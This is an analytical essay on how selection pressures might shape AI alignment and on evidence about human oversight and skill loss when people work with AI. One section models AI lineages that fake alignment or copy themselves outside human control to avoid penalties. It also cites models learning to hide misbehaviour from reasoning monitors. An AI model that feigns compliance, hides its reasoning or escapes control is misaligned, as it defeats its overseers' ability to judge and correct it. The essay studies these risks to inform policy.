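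Such a rule needs a way to identify the systems it covers. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing five properties: whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in its successors, whether anything varies them, whether something selects among the variants, and whether the system has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. A sales agent that rewrote its own instructions every night and kept the versions that sold most would have inheritance, variation and selection. If it could also rent a server and start a copy of itself there, it would have all five properties.

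Rana and Singh would require developers to record each system's lineage and meet certain conditions before release. For example, agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, and developers would have to test that shutdown works. These are mostly yes-or-no rules, and the letter doesn't specify how much inheritance or variation would be too much. But inspectors could check compliance without first deciding whether the system is intelligent or deceptive.

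### Helping people as insurance

Boudry takes some comfort in how rarely parasites wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, and AI might not always need people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (draft dated November 2026), Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to ask whether AI that needed people would help them. They find that need alone is not enough, and that people must also give more help to the AI systems that have helped them than to those that haven't.

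The model's basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and release, lasting from about three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

Lo and Zhao define "aligned" by how an AI instance uses its resources, not by its goals or motives. In each cycle, an instance gains resources that can be used to create new instances. A self-directed instance uses all of them for this purpose, while an aligned instance devotes a fraction, c, to a service to people, such as public health or maintaining infrastructure. A lineage passes on f, the share of its instances that act in the aligned way.

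In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m new instances and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c), so alignment is a disadvantage. But each cycle has a probability p of bringing a shock that hits the whole lineage at once. This might be a fault in the weights (the learned numbers that all the copies share), a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, how many successors an instance has depends on restoration:

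- The lineage's own ability to restore itself gives every instance hA successors.
- People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Each instance they restore has hH further successors.

The parameter s measures how accurately people target their help. At 0.5 they do no better than chance, and at 1 they restore every aligned instance and no others. The gap between the probability of restoring an aligned instance and that of restoring any other instance is r = 2s − 1.

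A lineage's growth over many cycles is the product of its growth in each cycle, so one disastrous cycle can undo dozens of good ones. The model therefore ranks lineages by the average logarithm of their growth, which weights near-extinction very heavily.

Suppose that one shock comes in 50 cycles, the service uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources, people restore every aligned instance and no others after the shock, and the lineage can't restore itself. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal cycles but dies out in the shock. A wholly aligned lineage is fully restored but loses 5 per cent of its growth in each normal cycle. A lineage in which 40 per cent of instances are aligned loses only 2 per cent, and people restore that 40 per cent. By the end of the 50 cycles, it is about 1.8 times as large as the wholly aligned one.

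In this simple case, the best aligned share f to hold as insurance is p/c, which is 0.02/0.05, or 0.40. Slightly raising f increases the number of survivors in proportion to 1/f, but only in the fraction p of cycles that bring a shock. In the other cycles, it reduces growth in proportion to c/(1 − fc). The gain and the loss balance when f = p/c.

Benefiting people in general doesn't give aligned AI systems a reproductive advantage. If aligned instances make people richer, and people then build more data centres for every AI system, self-directed rivals gain just as much without having contributed anything. Only targeted help gives the helpful lineage an advantage, so the favoured share is zero when s is 0.5.

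### A worked example

If people give no rewards in normal times and s is above 0.5, natural selection favours this aligned share:

f* = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/r − (1−p)(hA/hH)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second subtracts the human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, since they get some of the protection without being aligned. The third subtracts the lineage's capacity to restore itself relative to the human capacity, because a lineage that can repair itself needs less insurance.

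The figures below are illustrative. They keep p at 0.02 and c at 0.05.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair relative to human capacity (hA/hH) | Insurance value | Lost to mistaken help | Lost to self-repair | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | about 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | about 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0 |

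With 90 per cent accuracy, the favoured share reaches zero when self-repair is about 23 per cent of human capacity. Selection could therefore stop favouring AI that helps people well before AI could restore itself as well as humans can restore it. Poor targeting has the same effect. In this example, once s falls to about 0.78, selection does not favour alignment even in a lineage that cannot repair itself.

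Rewards in normal times could change these results completely. Let B be the reward, measured as a fraction of the new instances that a self-directed instance would normally leave. Selection favours full alignment whenever rB is at least c. In the example, with s at 0.9, a reward of 6.25 per cent would be enough. A reward of that size seems plausible, since customers already pay for AI services they find useful. But customers also pay for things that are bad for them or for others. If they reward such things, then s, measured by how well they target real benefits to people, could be close to 0.5.

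### When AI needs people less

Lo and Zhao then ask whether the conditions for alignment would last. In their model, a lineage can put resources into serving people or into its own repair systems, and selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same sacrifice. Once self-repair gives more protection, the favoured share of resources for serving people drops straight to zero rather than declining gradually.

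Population growth alone can have the same effect. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share of that help shrinks as the AI population grows. Self-repair then matters more relative to human help, even if it doesn't improve. If AI can keep growing without human help, the aligned share that selection favours eventually falls to zero and stays there.

People may also stop targeting their help. Finding out which systems deserve help takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, including those who made no effort. In the model, people who make the effort therefore have fewer descendants, and if the benefits are fully shared, such people disappear. If they keep some extra benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only once enough other people do it too. This is the least realistic part of the model, because people don't reliably inherit a policy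 towards AI companies from their parents. A government could tax everybody and hire inspectors within a few years. The underlying problem is still real, because each country or company may hope that another will pay for the inspections.

Even if selection favours some alignment, it may be too little to keep the human population growing. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence has no upper limit, more than half of AI activity must be aligned for the human population to grow whatever the amount of AI. The highest aligned share in the worked example was 0.40.

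The outcome can also depend on luck. Two simulations had identical settings and starting populations. In one, five shocks during the first human generation held AI back, which gave people time to multiply and become better able to restore AI. This made alignment more valuable to AI, and both populations grew. In the other, there was only one early shock, and AI expanded quickly while the human population declined. Alignment fell as people became less able to help AI. Alignment rose far enough to protect people within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories.

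AI in those simulations could partly restore itself. If it can't do so at all, and its influence on people has a ceiling, it can't drive the human population to zero in the model. As the human population falls, people restore less AI after each shock, so the AI population and the harm it causes shrink too. This supports Boudry's analogy with parasites, but only while AI depends on people to restore it.

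### Penalties that favour apparent compliance

People can also restrict the copying of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty, π, the fraction of new instances that such a system loses. If people judged perfectly and a system could not avoid the penalty, people would only need to set π above c, the cost of alignment.

The more realistic version includes errors in judging, which occur at a rate ε, and four inherited types of AI. The self-directed type behaves as before, while the compliant type actually provides the service. The "display" type stays self-directed but gives up some fitness to look aligned, and the "escape" type gives up some fitness to copy itself through channels that people don't control.

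In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces growth by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent, and evaluators make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. A penalty of 0.1 is too weak to stop the self-directed type from growing fastest. At 0.3, the compliant type grows fastest, keeping 87.3 per cent of unpenalised growth against 85 per cent for display. At 0.9, the compliant type keeps only 81.9 per cent, so display grows fastest. This happens because evaluators sometimes punish a compliant system by mistake, and harsher penalties slow its growth more, while a display system always passes. The compliant type grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556.

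The upper limit comes from evaluators' errors. If evaluators in this example were wrong in fewer than about 5.5 per cent of cases, compliance would win even at the maximum penalty. But if looking aligned were easier than being aligned, display would beat compliance at every penalty. Improving the tests and making them harder to fool would therefore do more good than maximising penalties. The danger has appeared in an experiment cited by Lo and Zhao, in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

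This result partly contradicts the claim that control over AI reproduction must be absolute. In the example, moderately strong but imperfect control selects for compliance because escape reduces fitness too much. Müller and colleagues could fairly reply that the model keeps this reduction fixed, whereas it would probably be smaller for more capable systems. If escape reduced fitness less than compliance does, it would do better at any penalty.

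Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when control ends. If people then help all AI systems indiscriminately and alignment reduces reproduction by 5 per cent per AI generation, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value within 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation. The decline is much slower if people keep helping selectively. In simulations of selective help, the average aligned share had a mean of at least 0.87 over the first human generation, even in a case where it eventually settled at 0.20. A society that lifted its restrictions might see little change for decades and conclude that it had never needed them.

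### How much independence people keep

Penalties require people who can evaluate AI and get by without it. In an appendix on human independence, Lo and Zhao ask whether natural selection would preserve enough of these people. In their model, staying independent of AI reduces a person's reproduction by a fraction cH in normal times. The AI systems people rely on fail with probability pH in each human generation, and only independent people have children in a generation when that happens.

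The favoured share of independent people is pH/cH, capped at 1. The reasoning is the same as for AI and its insurance, with the roles reversed. The more reliable AI becomes, the less people gain from keeping the ability to do without it.

The model also makes the penalty that people can impose proportional to the share who remain independent. Even with perfect judgment, people need a penalty larger than c, the cost of alignment, to favour compliance over self-direction, and selection may leave too few independent people to impose one. Suppose independence costs 30 per cent, alignment costs 20 per cent, and the penalty would be 0.5 if everybody were independent. At least 40 per cent of people must then be independent, which requires at least a 12 per cent chance of a failure in each human generation. If the chance of a failure in each AI generation is 1 per cent, this takes 13 AI generations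 per human generation. If it is 0.2 per cent, it takes 64. Improving AI's reliability could therefore weaken human control without anyone deciding to give it up.

The reproductive part of this argument is very artificial. A software outage won't stop a doctor who can't read scans without AI from having children. But a hospital could reason in much the same way when it sets its training budget. Unaided practice takes time every week, and if the software hardly ever fails, managers may see little benefit in it. Hospitals that skip the practice could save money and expand. Unlike natural selection, a health authority can foresee a rare failure and require the practice anyway. Lo and Zhao likewise say that keeping control may take institutions that preserve more independence than individual incentives would.

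### How far the assumptions hold

Lo and Zhao treat people and AI as two separate populations that affect each other's growth. If the two became a human–AI composite of the kind Rainey describes, it would no longer make sense to ask how well one side targets its help to the other. A more immediate problem is that their model leaves out companies. When an AI system fails today, employees of the company that owns it will restore it if it makes money. The accuracy of "human" targeting therefore depends on whether serving the public is profitable for that company. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the organisations developing and deploying AI may influence selection in ways they haven't modelled.

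The insurance argument also assumes that instances in a lineage act independently, so that some can be aligned while others aren't. Copies with the same weights might all behave alike. Lo and Zhao analyse the extreme case in which every instance in a lineage does the same thing in each cycle, and find that selection favours either full alignment or none. With the worked example's figures of 90 per cent accuracy and no self-repair, their formula for this case gives 0, compared with 0.28 for independent copies. With perfect targeting, it gives 1 rather than 0.40. The results are therefore very sensitive to the independence assumption, which may well be false.

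The results about human decline depend on a stylised harm term, which assumes that any activity by a self-directed instance reduces human population growth, without specifying how. A company that reinvested all its AI earnings in more AI would count as harmful even if its customers were happy with their purchases. The model also measures the human side by population, which is a poor measure of control because people could become more numerous while deciding less and less. The formula for the favoured aligned share doesn't use the harm term, so it would still hold if this part of the model were wrong.

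Nobody has fitted any of this to data. Lo and Zhao know of no record of events that match their definition of a shock, in which a lineage's unrestored instances all disappear, so p is close to a guess. To see how much the guesses matter, they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them. Together, more favourable ranges for shocks, targeting, costs and the alignment people need raised this to 99.7 per cent. Adding a 20 per cent reward in normal times, with the original ranges unchanged, raised the original figure to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages describe the chosen ranges and are not forecasts.

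Human independence should be easier to measure than the chance of a shock, because researchers can take AI away from people who have been using it and see how well they manage.

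## Experiments on judgment and skill when people work with AI

Researchers study whether people and AI work well together by comparing how well a person does a task alone, how the AI does alone, and how the two do together. They also test people after taking the AI away, to see whether they have come to depend on it.

### Synergy and improvement

Suppose a person answers 70 per cent of a set of questions correctly, an AI system answers 80 per cent, and the two together answer 77 per cent. The AI has raised the person's score by seven points, but someone who only wanted correct answers would have done better to use the AI alone. Researchers call the result augmentation when the pair beats the person alone, and synergy only when it beats the better of the two, which here would take a score above 80 per cent.

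Synergy matters for the integration claim because, in integration, the work suffers if either partner leaves. In this example, the answers would be more accurate without the person. The law or the need for someone to take responsibility may be reasons to keep her, but on accuracy alone she is a candidate for replacement.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most used simpler AI than today's chatbots. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary, and corrects for small samples.

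On average, the pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone but 0.23 below the better partner. If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the pair would score about six points above the person and two points below the better partner, much like the pair in the example.

Results differed widely between types of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27, when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, but better, by 0.19, when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't.

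Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. When the person was better, pairs outperformed the person working alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI system for several tasks. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews and better than it at identifying birds, and only in identifying birds did pairs do better than both the person and the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial of medical diagnosis with a more capable system, GPT-4. Doctors who used it did hardly better than doctors without it, and far worse than GPT-4 alone.

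| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person | Compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 80 | 77 | +7 | −3 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Diagnosing patients (median score) | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |

If people always settled on an answer midway between their own and the AI's, no pair could beat its better partner. The bird-watchers and their AI did better together than either did alone, probably because the bird-watchers recognised when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are bad at the task can't tell, so they make the results worse when they correct the AI.

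In more than 95 per cent of these experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. On the hotel reviews, people would have scored 73 per cent instead of 69 if they had accepted every suggestion, but then they would have had no influence on the answers. Poor synergy is therefore partly a result of leaving the final decision to a person. Whether doing so is worthwhile depends on which errors the person catches. An average accuracy score doesn't show this, because it counts harmless and disastrous mistakes equally.

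### Newer models and misplaced trust

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. This time AI agents did most of the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance. The analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35.

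This looks slightly worse than the 2024 result, but the two estimates are too uncertain to conclude that synergy has become rarer. The 2024 shortfall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.39, and the newer one from 0.18 to 0.52. When the researchers left out eight unusual experiments, the newer shortfall shrank to 0.20. They also checked only about 30 papers at each step of the agents' work, and they admit that the agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many probably used models that companies have since replaced.

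Even so, an almost entirely new set of experiments with more capable AI produced the same pattern, which makes it harder to blame the original result on primitive software. Better models alone may not solve the problem. In the 2024 results, human-AI pairs lost the most on tasks where the AI was already stronger than the person, and there will be more such tasks as AI improves.

A more promising idea is to divide the job between the person and the AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In the update, pairs that divided the work did better, both compared with people alone and compared with the better partner. However, those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so a proper test would need to randomly assign people to divided or undivided work.

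People make mistakes both by following an AI that is wrong and by ignoring one that is right. In an experiment Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and even experienced readers were affected. In another experiment, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and on average did no better with them than without them. Recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful when reading applications and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

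These results bear on whether people can see what a process is doing, which affects whether they can usefully change it. The radiologists were free to overrule any suggestion, but many didn't notice that they needed to. A hospital that treated the right to overrule as proof of control would have badly overestimated how much control its doctors had.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Margondai and colleagues report a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are out of date, and newer ones may not slow programmers down. The mistaken belief is more worrying than the slowdown, because people decide when to use AI partly by how much they think it helps.

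AI may also affect the goals people set. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, cite evidence that biased writing assistants can shift their users' views on important issues. Someone who asks for help with the wording of a letter and comes away with a different opinion has lost some control over what the letter is for, and may not realise it because she approved every sentence. This gives some support to Gutoreva and colleagues' argument that AI can shape the judgment people use to oversee it. Outside control may still work, because an assistant's developers can test it for such a bias and try to remove it.

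### What people can do after the AI is gone

The best-known experiment on losing access to AI, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in the ninth to eleventh grades. In each session, the students practised problems on material they had already covered, then sat an exam without any help. Some practised with "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, some with a modified version called "GPT Tutor", and the rest with only their notes and textbook.

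Students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse on the exam. These are relative differences, so a 17 per cent drop would turn a grade of 60 into about 50. Many students had asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high achievers overestimated how much they had learned. A student who can't solve a problem can't reliably check an AI's solution to it either, so the loss of skill affects oversight as well as exam results.

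*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-discussed study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, gives weaker evidence. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help, while the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. Connections between brain areas were weaker the more outside help people had. In the first session, 83 per cent of those using the language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written, and this group felt the least ownership of their essays.

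The sample was small, the paper had not been peer reviewed, and a published comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems with its analysis and reporting. People have also read too much into the lower brain activity. A person who lets software write most of her essay is doing less, so we would expect less brain activity while she does it, whether or not her brain has changed. Participants' difficulty quoting their essays is more interesting, because someone who doesn't know what her essay says can hardly be in charge of its argument.

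Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 American participants in total. In the first, one group worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 had been given each problem and its solution in advance, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had never had the AI solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

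That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and with the AI's help even people who couldn't do fractions would pass that test. A second experiment therefore selected people by a test they took without AI at the start. The gap in solving shrank, with the AI group at 71 per cent against 77, and the gap in skipping could have been chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 per cent against 89 and skipped more questions. The evidence that people do worse without the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more easily.

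People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the difference between the groups probably came from what they had just practised. The people without AI had worked through eleven or twelve problems by hand, while many of those with it had practised asking for answers. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the AI users may also have resented having to start working. This is still a kind of dependence, but it is far from deskilling.

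Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Only half the sessions allowed AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students from those sessions scored 6.7 percentage points higher, on a base of 56.3. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and without AI they wrote essays that were better in style and more relevant to the question.

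The test had only five multiple-choice questions. A few more students broke the rules on it in the AI sessions, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains little of the gain. I suspect AI helped these undergraduates but harmed the Turkish students because it took over a different part of the work. The Turkish exam tested problem-solving, which the AI had done for many of the students. The American test covered facts and concepts. Students who had AI spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more reading and searching, so the AI had freed time for the activity that prepared them for the test.

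This explanation also fits a study of software engineers that Contractor and Reyes mention. Those who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without the assistant. But nobody has tested the explanation directly. Researchers could do so by giving all students the same AI help and varying whether the final test covers the part the AI did or the part it left to them.

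### Designs that preserved learning

The Turkish trial, usually cited as a warning, also contains one of the best examples of how to avoid the problem. GPT Tutor used the same underlying model as GPT Base, but teachers had helped write its instructions, which made it give hints instead of solutions. Students who used it did 127 per cent better than the textbook group in practice, a bigger gain than GPT Base produced. On the exam they did about as well as the textbook group, so the design prevented the harm but left them no better at mathematics than a textbook did. Bastani and colleagues say that these students were more likely to ask for help or to try an answer themselves.

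AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 per cent and those without hints by less than 2 per cent. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' could have been due to chance. The study shows that text from a language model can teach when the learner still has to solve the problem, although it is easy to do better than no help.

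People can also protect their own learning when using an ordinary chatbot by asking for hints or explanations instead of answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, practically the same as people without AI, who solved 77 per cent. Contractor and Reyes found a similar difference. Students who had the AI explain things kept their gains a week later, whereas those who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had it.

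*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's play in a game scored in discs while they had it, but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. The exception was a group who had often explained their reasoning to the AI as they played. In later games without it, they finished with nearly two more discs than people who had never had help.

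These comparisons call for caution because people chose whether to ask for hints or think aloud, and those who did may have been keener to learn. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups at the start in how many problems they solved or skipped. That counts against a difference in ability or motivation, though three easy problems are a rough test of either. The evidence for GPT Tutor is stronger because students didn't choose which version they got.

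Tankelevitch and colleagues collect designs meant to keep people thinking. They distinguish software that solves a task from software that helps a person reason to her own answer, for example by helping her divide the problem into parts or by asking why she prefers one option. When the software solves the task, she has to work backward from a finished answer to check whether it is right. Some designers go further and build assistants that deliberately argue with their users. Most of these designs are ideas or early prototypes, and it is unclear whether people would tolerate an argumentative assistant for long.

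Experience also changes what a person needs. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study of students correcting faulty code. Those who already understood the problem asked the AI specific questions and did well, while those who didn't asked vague questions and followed its unproductive suggestions. Contractor and Reyes likewise found larger gains among stronger students. The people most tempted to let AI do the work may therefore be the ones it harms most, and leaving everyone to develop good habits alone would probably widen the gap. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes one response, a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could not give answers and instead asked students about their strategy. The paper reports that AI can help students manage their own learning under such rules.

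Margondai and colleagues recommend that people who already have a skill regularly practice it without AI, as pilots fly manually to stay competent. They also suggest inserting known errors into the AI's output and counting how many a reviewer catches. A hospital could do this with draft X-ray reports to learn whether its doctors were checking the drafts or just signing them, as long as it removed the errors before they reached a patient.

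All of these designs rely on ordinary control from outside. Somebody decides that the software should give hints, or that staff should practise without it, and people are better able to work alone as a result. The weakness is that those who could set such limits may lack the power or the incentive to do so. A school can choose GPT Tutor for its classrooms, but a student at home can open an unrestricted chatbot in seconds, and a company whose customers want quick answers has little reason to withhold them.

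### From short-term dependence to a developmental stage

Taking the AI away can show that it caused a difference in what people do alone, which surveys can't. But people who score lower may have lost an ability, never acquired it, become less willing to make an effort, or just need a few minutes to get going again. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their experiments can't tell these explanations apart, and they say they don't know whether the effects would last for hours or days. Researchers could find out by teaching everyone again afterwards and timing how long the AI group takes to catch up. We would call the gap missed practice if one ordinary lesson closed it, but it would be much more serious if it remained after a whole term.

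Some studies cover longer periods but have other weaknesses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the analysis relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to AI and in whether students work under supervision. By contrast, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer use of AI, or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. That gives no sign that the effects build up over time, though studies of college courses are weak evidence about a decade of daily use.

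These experiments could not have established a new developmental stage, even if every result had been negative. A stage has to be general, and these experiments test one narrow task at a time. Liu and colleagues found lower scores in both fractions and reading, which is some evidence of a general effect, but the Vai studies showed that the effects of a thinking tool can stay closely tied to its use. A stage also has to be hard to undo, and the Turkish students were still attending a school that could teach them the same material again.

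Above all, a new stage of human development has to pass to the next generation. Most of the adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments, like the older people in the smartphone studies, had presumably learned the skill long before they had the technology. To test whether AI is such a stage, researchers would have to follow children for many years, some growing up with AI and some without it. This gets harder every year, because there may soon be few children growing up without AI.

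## What deployed AI systems show about who decides

To learn who makes the decisions in a workplace that uses AI every day, we need observations of AI in actual use, because experiments that take AI away can only show how people manage without it. Much of the observational evidence comes from the companies that build AI, which use it more heavily than almost anyone else. These companies choose what to publish about themselves, so their figures need more caution than an independent researcher's would.

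### Setting the goals

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its own research AI now does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None was at AL5, which would require the AI to identify a problem itself and see the work through to deploying a solution.

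By this definition, a person still sets the overall goal of work that Claude leads, because somebody has to write the prompt. The rise to 26 per cent means people are giving broader instructions and leaving more of the steps to the model. But a broad instruction also leaves the model to set some of the smaller goals. If a researcher asks for a cheaper way to train a model, the AI may decide which ideas to try first and when to give up on one, and those choices affect the result.

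Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that standard methods are lacking. The exact 26 per cent figure therefore deserves little weight. The increase since February is harder to dismiss, provided the company rated both months the same way.

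OpenAI gave a similar account that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), which states that "people still set our research priorities" and that people also judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This finding offers limited support because it measures the amount of text. A decision about what to study might take one sentence, while the code to study it takes thousands of lines, so agents could make many of the important decisions even if planning were a small share of their output.

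In OpenAI's figures, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention by a researcher. Some of those tasks would probably have failed if the researcher had left, and she would have taken much longer without the agent, so they fit the definition of integration quite well. The tasks that succeeded with no intervention look more like jobs given to a separate agent.

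OpenAI's researchers also seem to be coming to depend on these systems. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance has fallen in 2026 and one team has stopped holding the sessions. If the agents became unavailable, the researchers could start asking each other for help again, but the company would first have to rebuild the office hours it had let lapse. The change is small and the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but it shows an institution reorganising itself around AI.

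People may not keep setting the goals. OpenAI wants to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If OpenAI succeeds, it would need to revise its statement about who sets priorities, or at least distinguish the company's priorities from the questions its systems choose within them.

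Outside the laboratories, the best data on who decides come from programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A model listed the decisions in each session and whether the person or Claude made them. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session therefore resembles the use of a tool in that the person mostly chooses the goals, but Claude still made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions, which is a lot for a tool.

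People who understand the problem seem able to delegate a great deal and still direct the result. In these data, each instruction from an expert set off about twelve actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. Novices also succeeded less often, with success verifiable from the transcript in only 15 per cent of their sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people of at least intermediate skill.

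One weakness of the comparison is that the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. It rated people as more expert if they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert than she was. The analysis also left out automated uses, where nobody exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and people presumably make fewer of the decisions in them.

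### Seeing what the AI does

A person who sets a goal also needs to know what the AI has done to reach it. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People can't closely follow that much work while doing their own jobs, so they have to choose what to look at.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools. Its records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

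The company reached its target after ten months. Developers' average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end about 90 per cent carried a label showing that AI had written them. The typical pull request also got bigger, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues estimated that the gain they could link to each developer's own use of AI was about 1.5 times, less than the full doubling.

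Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company handled the extra work mainly with software.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

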